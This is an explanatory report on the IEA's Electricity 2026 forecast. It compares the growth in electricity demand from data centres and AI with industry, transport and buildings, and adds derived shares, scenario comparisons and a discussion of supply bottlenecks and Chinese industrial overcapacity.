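# Data centres and AI compared with other sources of electricity demand growth in the IEA's Electricity 2026

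## What Electricity 2026 forecasts and how it counts demand growth

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental organisation, publishes a study of the world's power systems and markets every year. The latest edition, *Electricity 2026*, forecasts that the world will use about 5,400 terawatt-hours more electricity in 2030 than in 2025. The IEA names industry, electric vehicles, air conditioning and data centres as the main drivers. Data centres, which house servers and their cooling and power equipment, account for roughly a twelfth of the increase, calculated from the IEA's figures.

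Electricity 2026 came out on 6 February 2026 (BOE Report, 2026). Its chapters cover demand, supply, grids, flexibility, emissions, prices and reliability. The IEA extended the forecast period from three years in earlier editions to five, from 2026 to 2030. It also changed its definition of demand to exclude the power sector's own electricity use, so figures from older editions are not directly comparable with the new ones, even for past years.

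Electricity use over a year is measured in terawatt-hours (TWh), and the power drawn or supplied at one moment is measured in gigawatts (GW). One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours, and one GW is a million kilowatts. A constant load of 1 GW uses 8.76 TWh over the 8,760 hours of a year. The forecast increase therefore equals a constant extra load of about 616 GW, though real loads rise and fall and grids have to meet the peaks. *Electricity 2026* puts the extra demand from electric two-wheelers in Kenya at 415 GW, but the country's record peak is below 2.4 GW, so the unit should presumably be gigawatt-hours.

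### Forecast and scenarios

*Electricity 2026* contains a single forecast, with one figure for each region in 2030. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, its long-term annual study, describes several possible futures, but readers often quote figures from the two as if they were interchangeable. The IEA (2025) explained in *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* that all the Outlook's scenarios start from the same energy data and share the same assumptions about population and economic growth, but differ in their policies, end goals and how quickly new technologies overcome obstacles.

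The Current Policies Scenario includes only laws and measures already in force and assumes slow progress against those obstacles. The Stated Policies Scenario adds policies that governments have announced but not yet adopted, and assumes that change can come faster. For example, under Japan's fuel-efficiency standard for cars, new cars reach about 4 litres per 100 km in 2030 in both scenarios. The figure then stays there in the Current Policies Scenario but falls to about 3 litres by 2050 in the Stated Policies Scenario. Two further scenarios work backwards from goals, one from net zero emissions by 2050 and the other from universal access to electricity and clean cooking.

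In the summary of the IEA's 2025 *Outlook*, *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, electricity demand rises by around 40% to 2035 under both current and stated policies, and by more than 50% on the net zero path. The agency does not present any of these scenarios as a forecast. The newest *Outlook*, published on 19 November 2026, again has a chapter on stated policies, *The Stated Policies Scenario* (2026).

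A forecast also depends on assumptions, but it combines them into one number. The IEA's growth forecast for the European Union assumes a moderate recovery in industrial demand, and its forecast for India moves in line with the International Monetary Fund's forecasts of economic growth. *Electricity 2026* includes no alternative path in which European industry stays flat, so readers would have to lower the total themselves.

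### The global total

Electricity 2026 forecasts that world electricity demand will rise from 28,199 TWh in 2025 to 33,594 TWh in 2030 (summary table, p. 216), an increase of 5,395 TWh, or 19%. The IEA expresses this as average growth of 3.6% a year. It labels the period 2026–2030 but measures growth from the end of 2025, so "2026–2030" and "2025–2030" describe the same five years of growth.

The world will add about 1,100 TWh of electricity demand a year, compared with an average of 700 TWh a year between 2015 and 2025. The report's summary, the IEA's *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*, describes annual demand growth, measured in terawatt-hours, as 50% higher than in the previous decade. The percentage growth rate rises less steeply, from 2.8% to 3.6%, because each percentage point now applies to a larger total. In the launch statement, the IEA's *Global electricity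 demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* (2026), Keisuke Sadamori, the agency's director of energy markets and security, said the total increase to 2030 equals "adding more than two European Unions". The EU used 2,492 TWh in 2025, so the increase is about 2.2 times its annual consumption. Emerging economies account for nearly 80% of the increase.

Demand is smaller than generation because power stations consume some of the electricity they produce and more is lost on the way to customers. The IEA forecasts that generation will rise from 32,001 TWh to 37,875 TWh, a calculated increase of 5,874 TWh, which is nearly 500 TWh more than the 5,395 TWh increase in demand. A driver's share of demand growth should therefore be calculated as a percentage of 5,395 TWh. Using the increase in generation from the supply chapter instead gives a slightly lower percentage.

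Electricity demand grew by 3% in 2025, the forecast's starting year, after growing by 4.4% in 2024, when heatwaves and strong industrial activity raised consumption. A mild base year can inflate forecast growth, since part of the later increase is only a return to normal weather. This effect looks small at world level, because less cooling and more heating nearly cancelled out in 2025, leaving a net effect on buildings of under 10 TWh, according to the IEA's annual review of energy use, *Electricity demand grew more than twice as fast as overall energy demand*.

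The IEA has since revised the 2025 figure using newer data. It published its *Electricity Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) on 23 July 2026 (Biller, 2026, *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*). The update's demand chapter, *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*, puts 2025 consumption at 28,600 TWh, about 400 TWh above the February figure. Its new forecast is for growth of 3.6% in 2026 and 3.8% in 2027, which would bring consumption to 30,700 TWh in 2027.

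The revision mostly raises the level of demand and changes the pace of growth little. The update still gives growth of 3% for 2025. If the IEA had raised only the 2025 figure, growth that year would have been 4.4% (a calculation), so it must have raised earlier years as well. Applying the February average of 3.6% to the new base for two years also gives about 30,700 TWh. The pace held up despite a war in the Middle East that temporarily removed nearly a fifth of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas. The IEA warns that the hostilities could still weaken the world economy and reduce electricity demand, while a strong El Niño, a weather pattern that raises cooling needs in many regions, could increase it. The update stops at 2027, so it doesn't replace the February figures for 2030.

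### Growth by category

*Electricity 2026* divides demand growth among four sectors: industry, buildings, transport and other. Buildings covers homes and commercial premises, and the IEA's chart splits it into cooling, heat pumps, data centres and the rest. The online version of the demand chapter, *The Age of Electricity has arrived, underpinned by strong demand growth*, gives buildings 49% of the growth to 2030 and transport more than 10%. Cooling, data centres and heat pumps make up "almost half" of the growth in buildings. The chapter gives no worldwide share for industry.

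The remaining detail is in the chart, which has bars and an axis but no values in the printed report. The IEA also has an interactive version online, *Global electricity total demand growth by sector and end-use, 2015-2030* (2026). The trade publication PV Tech reproduced the chart in *Electricity demand to grow rapidly in 'new era' for energy, says IEA* (2026) and gave figures for data centres of 206 TWh for 2020–2025 and over 460 TWh for 2025–2030. These are increases over five years, but PV Tech called them data-centre "demand", which a reader could mistake for yearly consumption. A separate projection in the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* supports this reading, with data-centre consumption rising from 485 TWh in 2025 to 950 TWh in 2030, an increase of 465 TWh.

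| Category | Growth 2025–2030 | Share of growth | Where the figures come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| All electricity | 5,395 TWh | 100% | Calculation from the IEA's totals |
| Buildings | about 2,640 TWh | 49% | Share from the IEA; TWh a calculation |
| – of which data centres | over 460 TWh | about 8.5% | TWh from PV Tech; share a calculation |
| – of which cooling and heat pumps | under 860 TWh | under 16% | Calculation from the IEA's "almost half" |
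| – of which the rest | over 1,320 TWh | over 24% | Calculation from the IEA's "almost half" |
| Transport | over 540 TWh | more than 10% | Share from the IEA; TWh a calculation |
| Industry and other | under 2,210 TWh | under 41% | Calculation: what remains |

The calculated rows are approximate because the percentages behind them are. One percentage point of the total equals 54 TWh, so a share rounded to the nearest point, such as the 49% for buildings, can be off by up to 27 TWh. The figures for cooling and heat pumps are even less precise, since "almost half" might mean 46% or 49%.

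Industry accounts for most of the last row, and the regional figures in *Electricity 2026* provide a rough check. The IEA expects China's lighter industries to add close to 1,000 TWh. China's heavy industry adds about 160 TWh, Indian industry about 190 TWh (a third of India's growth), and the EU's industrial recovery about 50 TWh. Together these come to about 1,400 TWh, a quarter of the world's growth, without counting any other country. Unless industrial demand falls elsewhere, industry contributes between 1,400 and 2,200 TWh, three to nearly five times as much as data centres.

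Within buildings, demand in the "rest" row, which covers household appliances and most other equipment in homes and offices, grows by nearly three times as much as demand from data centres.

The IEA forecasts a mix of demand growth similar to the one it reports for 2025, when buildings contributed nearly 45% of the increase and transport over 10%. Transport's share changed more before the forecast period, since it had averaged only 4% over the previous decade.

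### Growth rate, share of growth and share of consumption

Data centres can look enormous or marginal depending on which of three percentages a writer uses. All three are correct and either appear in IEA publications or can be derived from them.

Data centres used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, while total demand grew by 3%. But they accounted for only about 9% of the growth in demand, adding 70 TWh of the IEA's total of around 800 TWh for all uses. Their share of consumption was smaller still, at about 1.7% in 2025 (calculated from the February total), and the IEA expects it to be around 3% in 2030.

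A simple relation connects the three:

share of growth = share of consumption at the start × (own growth rate ÷ total growth rate)

Data centres used about 415 TWh in 2024 (485 less 70), or 1.5% of the world's electricity. In 2025 their use grew by 17% and total demand by 3%, so they accounted for about 8.5% of the growth (1.5% × 17 ÷ 3), which matches the 9% above within rounding. From 2025 to 2030, their use is forecast to grow by 96% and total demand by 19%. Data centres start that period with 1.7% of demand and grow about five times as fast as the total, so they again account for about 8.5% of the growth.

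A slow-growing sector can add far more terawatt-hours than a fast-growing one if it starts out large enough. China's industry uses around 60% of the country's electricity. Its electricity use grew by only 3.7% in 2025, more slowly than China's total demand at 5.1%, but by the same formula it still accounted for more than 40% of the country's growth that year.

Share of growth is the most important of these measures for comparing drivers of demand, because it puts every driver on the same base. Confusing the measures usually overstates the role of data centres. They accounted for less than a tenth of the increase in demand in 2025, but comparing their 17% growth rate with the 3% rate for total demand can make them seem responsible for most of it. Looking only at their share of consumption can understate their role. Data centres will use only 3% of the world's electricity in 2030, but their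 share of growth is about three times that, and new power stations and grid connections have to serve the growth.

Growth rates also depend on the period. The 17% is for a single year, while the projected rise from 485 to 950 TWh works out to an average of about 14% a year, still four times the growth rate of total demand.

### What falls inside each category

The chart does not show AI separately. Its data-centre line covers every kind of data centre, including those that store files, stream video or run a company's accounts. The IEA tracks AI-focused data centres, built mainly to train or run AI models, separately in other work. Its statement on that research, *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, reports that electricity use at these sites rose faster than the 17% for data centres as a whole, and that it will triple by 2030 while use by all data centres doubles. Attributing the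 full 460 TWh to AI would therefore count a good deal of ordinary computing as AI.

Electricity 2026 counts data centres in the buildings sector, along with shops and apartment blocks, so their 8.5% of demand growth is already part of the 49% for buildings and should not be added to it. This classification also affects how sectors rank. The IEA expects buildings to grow more in absolute terms than any other sector. Without data centres, buildings would add about 2,180 TWh, or 40% of the total. Industry and "other" together add no more than about 2,210 TWh. If "other" is small, industry would then be roughly level with buildings, and the rounded percentages are too coarse to show which would grow more.

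National statistics may use different categories. *Electricity 2026* reports that in China, electricity demand from information technology and digital services, which include 5G mobile networks as well as data centres, grew by 17% in 2025. This is the same as the worldwide growth rate for data centres, but the Chinese figure covers a broader category.

The IEA counts factories as industry whatever they make. In its passage on the United States, it lists semiconductor and battery plants among the new industrial loads, and in China it places solar panel and battery manufacturing within the machinery industry. The electricity used to make an AI chip therefore counts under industry, and the electricity used to run it counts under data centres. Similarly, making an electric car's battery adds to industrial demand, while charging the car adds to transport demand. The data-centre and transport figures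 leave out supply chains, which is reasonable accounting but somewhat understates the full effect of these technologies on the grid.

Heat pumps, which supply heat by moving it from a colder place to a warmer one, also fall into more than one category. The chart's heat-pump line is part of buildings, but the IEA also mentions heat pumps in Chinese factories as one source of growth in industrial demand.

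The chart combines growth in output with electrification, the replacement of fuel with electricity. A factory adds to industrial demand whether it replaces a gas boiler with an electric one or opens a second production line, but only the new boiler reduces the fuel it burns. The IEA expects electricity's share of final energy consumption to rise from 21% in 2025 to 24% in 2030, which is a partial measure of electrification. The share can also rise without anyone replacing fuel, if activities that already run on electricity, such as data centres, grow faster than the rest of the economy.

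## Data centres and AI

PV Tech reported an increase of over 460 TWh in data centres' electricity demand between 2025 and 2030, more than double the 206 TWh increase of the previous five years.

The newer figure agrees with the IEA's *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (April 2026), which puts data-centre use in 2030 at 945 TWh before rounding (p. 108), 460 TWh more than in 2025. The older figure, 206 TWh, fits less exactly. Subtracting it from the 485 TWh used in 2025 gives 279 TWh for 2020, compared with about 265 TWh based on *Energy demand from AI*, a chapter of the IEA's 2025 report *Energy and AI*. That chapter gives 415 TWh for 2024 after five years of growth at 12% a year. Growth was probably uneven over those years, which could explain the gap.

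These figures all come from the same agency, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Even the 2025 total is an estimate. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, the largest cloud and internet companies, used 110 TWh in 2024, about a quarter of the world total for data centres, and the IEA had to estimate Amazon's share from its water use. The agency relies on a model for most other operators.

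### How much of the growth comes from AI

AI-focused data centres have many servers with accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that do many calculations at once. Electricity use at these sites grew by 50% in 2025. The IEA expects it to more than triple by 2030, to around 465 TWh (p. 26).

If consumption at AI-focused data centres exactly tripled to reach 465 TWh in 2030, it would have been 155 TWh in 2025, so "more than triple" means it was somewhat lower. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026), a set of slides from an IEA analyst, puts the rise at conventional data centres over the same five years at 40%. Conventional sites use 480 TWh in 2030 (945 less 465), so they would have used about 343 TWh in 2025, leaving 142 TWh for AI-focused sites. The table therefore gives a range of 142–155 TWh.

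| Type of data centre | 2025 | 2030 | Growth | Share of world demand growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused | 142–155 TWh | 465 TWh | 310–323 TWh | about 6% |
| Conventional | 330–343 TWh | 480 TWh | 137–150 TWh | under 3% |
| All | 485 TWh | 945 TWh | 460 TWh | 8.5% |

All these figures are calculated except the 2025 and 2030 totals and the 465 TWh. AI-focused sites account for about 6% of global electricity demand growth and at least two-thirds of the growth in data-centre demand. The same method gives a similar result for 2025, when AI-focused sites accounted for roughly 50 TWh of the sector's 70 TWh increase.

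Classifying data centres by building gives only an approximate measure of AI's electricity use, because AI-focused sites also contain ordinary servers and some AI runs on ordinary servers elsewhere. The 2025 report divided the growth by type of equipment. Accelerated servers accounted for almost half of the increase between 2024 and 2030, conventional servers for around 20%, other computing equipment for around 10%, and cooling and other infrastructure for around 20%. If cooling and other infrastructure are divided proportionally among the types of computing equipment, accelerated servers account for about 60% of the increase (calculated from these shares). This is slightly below the estimate by building and would put AI's share of world demand growth closer to 5%.

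### How the IEA models data-centre demand

The main input to the IEA's method is the number of servers that manufacturers ship each year. The IEA takes this number from the market research firm IDC, whose projections run to 2028, and compares it with data from other analysts. It then uses the shipments and the typical lifetime of a server to estimate how many servers are in place in a given year.

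It then estimates how much power each server draws. A server uses some electricity even when it has no work to do, so the IEA uses this formula (p. 106):

average power = (maximum power − idle power) × utilisation + idle power

Suppose a hypothetical server draws 10 kilowatts at most and 2 kilowatts when idle. At 50% utilisation, its average draw is (10 − 2) × 0.5 + 2 = 6 kilowatts, or about 53 megawatt-hours over a year. The average is more than half the maximum because the server draws power even when idle.

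The IEA adds the electricity used by storage drives and network equipment. It then accounts for cooling, power supply and lighting with a ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is the electricity a whole site uses divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. A PUE of 1.29 raises the total for the server in the example from 53 to 68 megawatt-hours a year. The IEA makes the calculation separately for each region and for three types of site: very large ones run by technology companies, ones that rent out space or computing, and ones that businesses run for themselves. It adds up the results to get the world total.

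Computing equipment in data centres used 352 TWh in 2025. Multiplying this by the average PUE of 1.38 (the ratio of a data centre's total electricity use to that of its computing equipment) gives a total of 486 TWh. For 2030, the IEA projects 732 TWh and a PUE of 1.29, which gives 944 TWh. If cooling and other overheads did not become more efficient and PUE stayed at 1.38, data centres would use about 1,010 TWh in 2030, or 65 TWh more than the IEA projects.

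Data centres' electricity consumption depends on how many servers are installed, and that number can grow faster than annual shipments because most servers delivered in 2026 will still be running in 2029. The IEA projects that annual accelerator shipments will grow by a factor of 2.2 between 2025 and 2030, while consumption at AI-focused sites more than triples. Even if shipments stopped growing, consumption would keep rising until operators retired as much equipment each year as they installed.

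The method is useful because companies count the servers they sell, whereas few publish how much electricity their data centres use. Converting server numbers into electricity use is less reliable, because the IEA applies US estimates of server lifetimes, power draw and utilisation to the whole world. If Chinese operators, for example, leave their servers idle more often than American ones, the estimate for China will be too high.

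### Why total use rises while energy per task falls

The energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, according to the IEA. Better chips explain part of this, since leading AI processors have improved their performance per watt by 30–40% a year. Better models explain more, as research cited by the IEA found that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halves roughly every eight months. Combining these rates gives about a fourfold reduction in energy per task each year. The rest must come from other measures, such as using smaller models for simple jobs, handling many requests at once and storing results for reuse. Google reported a 33-fold reduction in energy per text prompt in the 12 months to May 2025.

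If the energy needed for a given task falls tenfold each year, people would have to request more than ten times as many of the same tasks each year for total consumption to rise. However, the tasks are changing. The IEA estimates that a medium-sized language model uses about 0.05 watt-hours of GPU electricity to answer a simple text query. An AI agent, which plans and carries out a job in several steps, uses about 50 watt-hours if its model reasons at length, though the IEA warns that this figure indicates only the order of magnitude. A user who switches from simple queries to such agents therefore multiplies the energy per request by about a thousand, which would take three years of tenfold savings to offset.

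Simple text queries account for very little of data centres' electricity use. Ten billion queries a day, roughly the number of internet searches worldwide, would use about 3.6 TWh a year at a high estimate of 1 watt-hour each, less than 1% of what data centres use now. According to Kauf, the electricity data centres use today would be enough to generate more text in a year than all the world's adults could read.

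Lower energy use also makes AI cheaper to run, and cheaper services attract more users. When the extra use outweighs the energy saved, economists call it the Jevons paradox. Major AI providers reported that their active users tripled and their revenue grew fivefold over the past year.

The IEA's formula doesn't include energy per task. If software becomes ten times more efficient and companies buy the same number of servers, the projected electricity use stays the same and the servers do more work. Efficiency lowers the projection only if companies respond by buying fewer servers or if the servers need less power. The IEA therefore infers growth in agents, video generation and other heavy uses largely from how much equipment companies plan to install. No company that has published its energy use per query has also said how it will divide its future capacity among these uses.

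### Supply bottlenecks

A company can have a data centre running in two to three years, but in many places a grid connection takes five to ten. Large transformers, which change the voltage between the grid and the site, take two to three years to arrive, and gas turbines take around five. Some developers plan their own gas-fired power stations to avoid the wait for a grid connection, but they then have to wait for turbines.

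With these delays, a developer who orders a gas turbine at the end of 2026 will receive it around the end of 2031, after the forecast ends in 2030. A developer who applies for a grid connection now and waits five years will also miss the forecast period. Much of the capacity that will run in 2030 must therefore already be in a queue, unless it can use spare capacity on the existing grid.

The supply of memory chips limits how many AI servers can be built. AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, which moves data much faster than ordinary memory but takes three times as much manufacturing capacity per gigabyte. The leading GPU systems had less than 150 gigabytes of it in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. Between late 2024 and early 2026, memory prices rose roughly tenfold, and stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks' in late 2025. A new chip factory takes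 about two years to bring into operation, so the IEA expects the shortage to last at least until late 2027. Analysts estimate that until then, memory makers can supply enough for at most 25 GW of AI servers a year. This is broadly in line with the IEA's central projection, so a much faster expansion before 2028 would need more memory than manufacturers are expected to be able to supply.

The war in the Middle East added another constraint by reducing the supply of helium, which chip factories need for cooling. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before the war damaged its plants. Chip makers in Taiwan and South Korea had bought more than half of their helium from the Gulf, and have been using stockpiles and buying from other suppliers.

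Local opposition also slows construction. In the second quarter of 2025, it blocked or delayed 20 projects in the United States with a combined planned investment of $98 billion.

### The IEA's other cases

The IEA's central projection, the Base Case, barely changed between the 2025 report and the April 2026 study. The agency also models three other cases. The Lift-Off Case assumes that people take up AI faster and suppliers overcome bottlenecks. The High Efficiency Case has the same demand for AI and digital services as the Base Case, but assumes greater energy savings in software, hardware and buildings. The Headwinds Case assumes that companies struggle to make money from AI, investment falls and local constraints delay construction.

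These are the April 2026 figures, with growth and shares calculated from the 485 TWh of 2025 and the world increase of 5,395 TWh.

| Case | Use in 2030 | Growth 2025–2030 | Share of world demand growth | Use in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift-Off | 1,008 TWh | 523 TWh | 9.7% | 1,637 TWh |
| Base | 945 TWh | 460 TWh | 8.5% | 1,193 TWh |
| High Efficiency | 868 TWh | 383 TWh | 7.1% | 1,013 TWh |
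| Headwinds | 833 TWh | 348 TWh | 6.5% | 942 TWh |

The cases in the 2025 report were much further apart. Consumption in Lift-Off tripled from 415 TWh in 2024 to about 1,250 TWh in 2030. In Headwinds it levelled off at around 700 TWh after 2030, so it was probably near that level in 2030. High Efficiency saved more than 15%, and the same saving in 2030 would have left about 800 TWh. All three 2030 figures are calculated or inferred from the IEA's descriptions, and they suggest that the range for 2030 shrank from about 550 TWh to 175 TWh in a year.

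The IEA lowered the Lift-Off case because of the bottlenecks. It describes Headwinds and High Efficiency as largely unchanged, except that they diverge from the Base Case later. High Efficiency did change little, from about 970 to 1,013 TWh in 2035, but Headwinds rose by about a third, from around 700 to 942 TWh. Elsewhere in the April study, the IEA still gives a range of 700 to 1,700 TWh for 2035, which fits the old cases better than the new ones. The newer 942 TWh is the better figure for a low estimate.

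The IEA has since published a higher figure. Under the Stated Policies Scenario in its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, data centres could use roughly 1,000 TWh a year by 2030, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). That is about 6% above the April Base Case and almost as high as the April Lift-Off Case. Data centres would then account for about 515 TWh of growth, or 9.5% of the February total. The comparison is loose, since the new figure is rounded and comes from one of the *Outlook*'s scenarios, but it suggests that the IEA now projects somewhat more growth by 2030 than it did in the spring.

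### Is the forecast too low or too high?

The best reason to think the IEA's projection is too low is the current pace of growth. Consumption at AI-focused sites grew by 50% in 2025, but the projection to 2030 works out at only 25–27% a year. If growth stayed at 50%, these sites would reach their projected 2030 consumption before the end of 2028 and would bring the total for all data centres to around 1,600 TWh by 2030. The IEA's satellite tracking suggests that construction is even faster, with the capacity of the most advanced AI sites more than tripling in 18 months.

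But growth at that rate needs far more equipment than the industry expects to ship. In the Base Case, each gigawatt of computing equipment uses about 5.4 TWh a year, including cooling. Reaching 1,600 TWh would take about 120 GW on top of the 92 GW that the IEA already expects operators to add by 2030. Companies would have to more than double the planned expansion, despite a memory shortage in the first two years. Growth well above the IEA's rate is possible for a year or two, but growth of 50% a year seems unlikely to last until 2030.

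Leading data-centre companies plan to spend $715 billion in 2026, 75% more than in 2025. The IEA's projection already requires $3.9 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030, an average of $780 billion a year, so spending would fall slightly short if it stayed at its 2026 level. The forecast would start to look low if spending rose by another 75% in 2027, at least for the years after the new sites opened.

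Building every planned project would at least double the world's commercial data-centre capacity. The Base Case also has this capacity doubling, from 85 to 171 GW by 2030, so most of the planned projects would have to be built or replaced by new ones. Some will not be built, because developers often apply for more sites than they intend to develop.

Financing is one reason the IEA's projections could be too high. The largest technology companies used to pay for data centres out of the cash their businesses generated, but their planned spending for 2026 will absorb nearly all of that cash, and AI companies issued about $200 billion of debt in 2025. Share prices across most of the industry stopped rising in late 2025 as investors began to doubt that AI would earn enough to justify the cost. A loss of confidence could slow construction within a year or two, as the Headwinds Case assumes. So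 far, though, the companies have increased their spending plans.

Text queries use very little electricity, so most of the new capacity depends on uses such as agents and video, whose future scale is uncertain. Companies may also need fewer servers than they planned if they find that small models are good enough for most work. However, data-centre electricity use has accelerated in recent years despite enormous improvements in efficiency. The IEA also notes that competition pushes companies to offer more capable models than a task needs. In its High Efficiency Case, further efficiency gains could save only 77 TWh by 2030.

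The IEA's method starts with server shipments, so it could overestimate consumption if companies buy servers they can't power. Long waits for grid connections make this more likely. The IEA's projections allow for supply constraints, but it can't know how many delivered servers will be waiting for power in 2030.

Growth to 2030 seems slightly more likely to exceed the February forecast than to fall short of it. The latest scenario is higher, and companies have so far kept to their spending plans despite investors' doubts. The bottlenecks make a very large overshoot hard by 2030. They should ease after that, and the IEA's highest and lowest cases for 2035 differ by nearly 700 TWh.

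### Could data centres match transport?

Data centres would have to use about 1,025 TWh in 2030 for their growth to equal transport's minimum of 540 TWh (485 plus 540).

The April Base Case falls 80 TWh short of the threshold. Closing that gap would take about 15 GW of extra computing equipment, less than the roughly 20 GW of accelerated servers that the IEA expects companies to add each year by the end of the decade. The April Lift-Off Case falls 17 TWh short. The scenario in the latest *Outlook* falls about 25 TWh short, but its figure is rounded, so the exact one could be on either side of the threshold. Only the 2025 version of Lift-Off, at about 1,250 TWh, clearly exceeds the threshold, and the IEA has since abandoned that version.

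The IEA gives transport's share of demand growth as "more than 10%". Data centre consumption would have to reach 1,025 TWh to match a 10% share, and almost 1,080 TWh to match 11%. Transport therefore probably contributes more growth than data centres, but the two are close enough that a modest revision to either forecast could reverse the order.

### Data centres in China

China's data centres used 117 TWh in 2025, and the IEA expects them to use 277 TWh in 2030 (p. 110). This increase of 160 TWh is about 35% of the expected global growth in data-centre electricity use. The United States accounts for a larger share, and the two countries together account for nearly 80%.

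To reach the forecast 277 TWh, electricity use by China's data centres must grow by an average of 19% a year, faster than the roughly 15% growth in 2025. Government policy mostly supports this growth. China has registered 42 clusters with more than 10,000 GPUs each, and it has upgraded the fibre-optic network that links data centres in the west of the country with users in the east. But senior officials, including the president, have warned against building too much, and developers have recently cancelled many projects. These warnings make the forecast for China less certain.

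In *Electricity 2026*, data centres account for roughly 15% of the growth in electricity demand from China's buildings sector, close to the worldwide share of about 17% (a calculation). The IEA expects China's total demand to grow by about 2,700 TWh, close to half of the world's increase. Data centres make up only about 6% of China's total growth, compared with around half in the United States. Chinese industry adds about 1,160 TWh, roughly seven times as much as the country's data centres.

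## Industry

Industry adds more demand than data centres in the forecast mainly because it already uses far more electricity. Chinese industry alone used about 5,700 TWh in 2025 (calculated from the IEA's figures, p. 21). Growth of 1% from that level adds 57 TWh, while all the world's data centres added 70 TWh in 2025. Chinese industry therefore needs to grow by only about 3.8% a year to add 1,160 TWh by 2030, two and a half times as much as data centres are forecast to add worldwide.

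The IEA expects industrial demand worldwide to grow faster than in the past decade, especially in light industries. The calculated increase is 1,400 to 2,200 TWh, and China accounts for more than half of it even at the top of that range. Indian industrial demand grows by about 190 TWh, up from about 155 TWh in the previous five years (both calculated from the IEA's shares).

### Heavy and light industry in China

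The IEA defines heavy industry as iron and steel, chemicals and petrochemicals, and non-metallic minerals such as cement. It classes all other industry as "non-heavy", or light, including machinery, vehicles, textiles and food. The name is a little misleading because the group also includes aluminium and other non-ferrous metals, whose smelters use very large amounts of electricity.

| Part of Chinese industry | Share of China's demand growth in the 2010s | 2020–2025 | 2025–2030 | Growth 2025–2030 |
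|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 15–20% | well below 10% | about 6% | about 160 TWh |
| Light | 33% (2010–2015) | more than 40% | about 38% | close to 1,000 TWh |
| All industry | about 54% (2016–2020) | about 50% | about 44% | about 1,160 TWh |

The 44% comes from subtracting the 6 percentage points by which the IEA expects industry's share to fall (p. 22). Subtracting heavy industry's share from the 44% gives the 38%. The figures in the last column for heavy industry and for industry as a whole are also calculated.

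Industry's share falls because other uses grow faster, while its own yearly increase in terawatt-hours hardly changes. China's total demand grew by an average of 450 TWh a year over the past decade, and industry accounted for a little over half of that, or about 230 TWh a year. The IEA forecasts the same pace for industry over the next five years, which is more modest than the figure of 1,000 TWh for light industry might suggest.

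Most of the growth in industrial electricity demand between 2021 and 2025 came from light industries, particularly machinery, which includes the electricity-intensive manufacture of solar panels and batteries. Solar panel manufacturers purify silicon at high temperatures, melt it to grow crystals and slice the crystals into thin wafers. Battery makers dry coated electrodes in ovens, assemble cells in rooms with very dry air, and charge and discharge each cell before selling it. Most of the equipment for these processes runs on electricity from the day a factory opens.

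### Electrification and output growth

The IEA attributes growth of 3–4% a year in Chinese industrial demand mainly to the electrification of processes, including heat pumps, and "robust factory output" (p. 22).

A simple identity separates the two causes:

electricity use = output × energy per unit of output × electricity's share of that energy

New production lines raise industrial output, and replacing fuel with electricity raises electricity's share of industrial energy use. Efficiency gains, or a shift towards products that need less energy, lower the energy used per unit of output.

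Suppose a food factory uses 10 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity a year for its machines and burns 30 GWh of gas in a boiler, which delivers 27 GWh of heat. If the factory doubles its output with a second identical line, it uses 10 GWh more electricity and 30 GWh more gas. If it instead keeps output the same and replaces the boiler with a heat pump that delivers three units of heat per unit of electricity, it uses 9 GWh more electricity and no gas. Electricity use rises by almost the same amount in both cases.

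An ordinary electric boiler would need about 27 GWh to produce the same heat, three times as much as the heat pump. Heat pumps work best at moderate temperatures, for example in drying, washing and food processing. Hotter processes need other equipment, such as the electric arc furnaces that melt scrap steel. An arc furnace uses roughly half a megawatt-hour per tonne of steel, so moving 100 million tonnes of production from coal-fired blast furnaces to arc furnaces would increase electricity demand by up to 50 TWh. The IEA's forecast for Chinese heavy industry leaves limited room for such a shift, because steel, cement and chemicals together add only about 160 TWh and the agency expects significant growth in chemicals.

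The IEA doesn't say how much of the industrial growth comes from each cause. It gives electricity's share of final energy use only for whole economies. In China this share has doubled since 2005 and passed 27% in 2025, but that figure includes electric cars, air conditioners and data centres as well as factories.

The list of growing industries suggests that higher output is the larger cause, since a new battery or solar factory adds to electricity demand without replacing a fuel-burning process. Data for 2026 also suggest this. Beijing Youth Daily's *工信部：前三季度规上工业增加值同比增长5.3%* (2026) reports that Chinese industry's value added (the value of its products minus the cost of materials and other inputs) rose by 5.3% in the first nine months of the year. Industrial electricity use rose by 4.3%, so each unit of value added took about 1% less electricity than a year earlier. Electricity use per unit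 would normally rise if factories were replacing fuel with electricity on a large scale.

This is weak evidence because the mix of products also changed. Value added in electronics manufacturing rose by 15.8%, and the industry produces a lot of value per kilowatt-hour, so its growth could hide fuel switching elsewhere. Still, most of the 1,000 TWh in light industry probably depends on factories making more goods.

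In a downturn, factories that have replaced their boilers will keep using electricity for heat as long as they operate, but factories will stop adding production lines if they can't sell their products.

### Overcapacity

Chinese factories already make more than they can sell. The authorities call the cause "involution", in which companies compete by expanding capacity and cutting prices instead of becoming more productive. According to the IEA, this competition caused part of the recent growth in industrial electricity demand (p. 25). Producer prices (what factories charge for their goods) had been lower than a year earlier in every month since October 2022. Factories sold an average of only 96% of their output in 2025. At the end of 2024, unsold solar panels in China had a capacity of about 165 GW, 15% more than the solar capacity advanced economies added that year.

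A solar panel that stays in a warehouse takes as much electricity to make as one that goes on a roof. Overcapacity has therefore raised electricity demand, and ending the overcapacity would lower demand, at least for a time.

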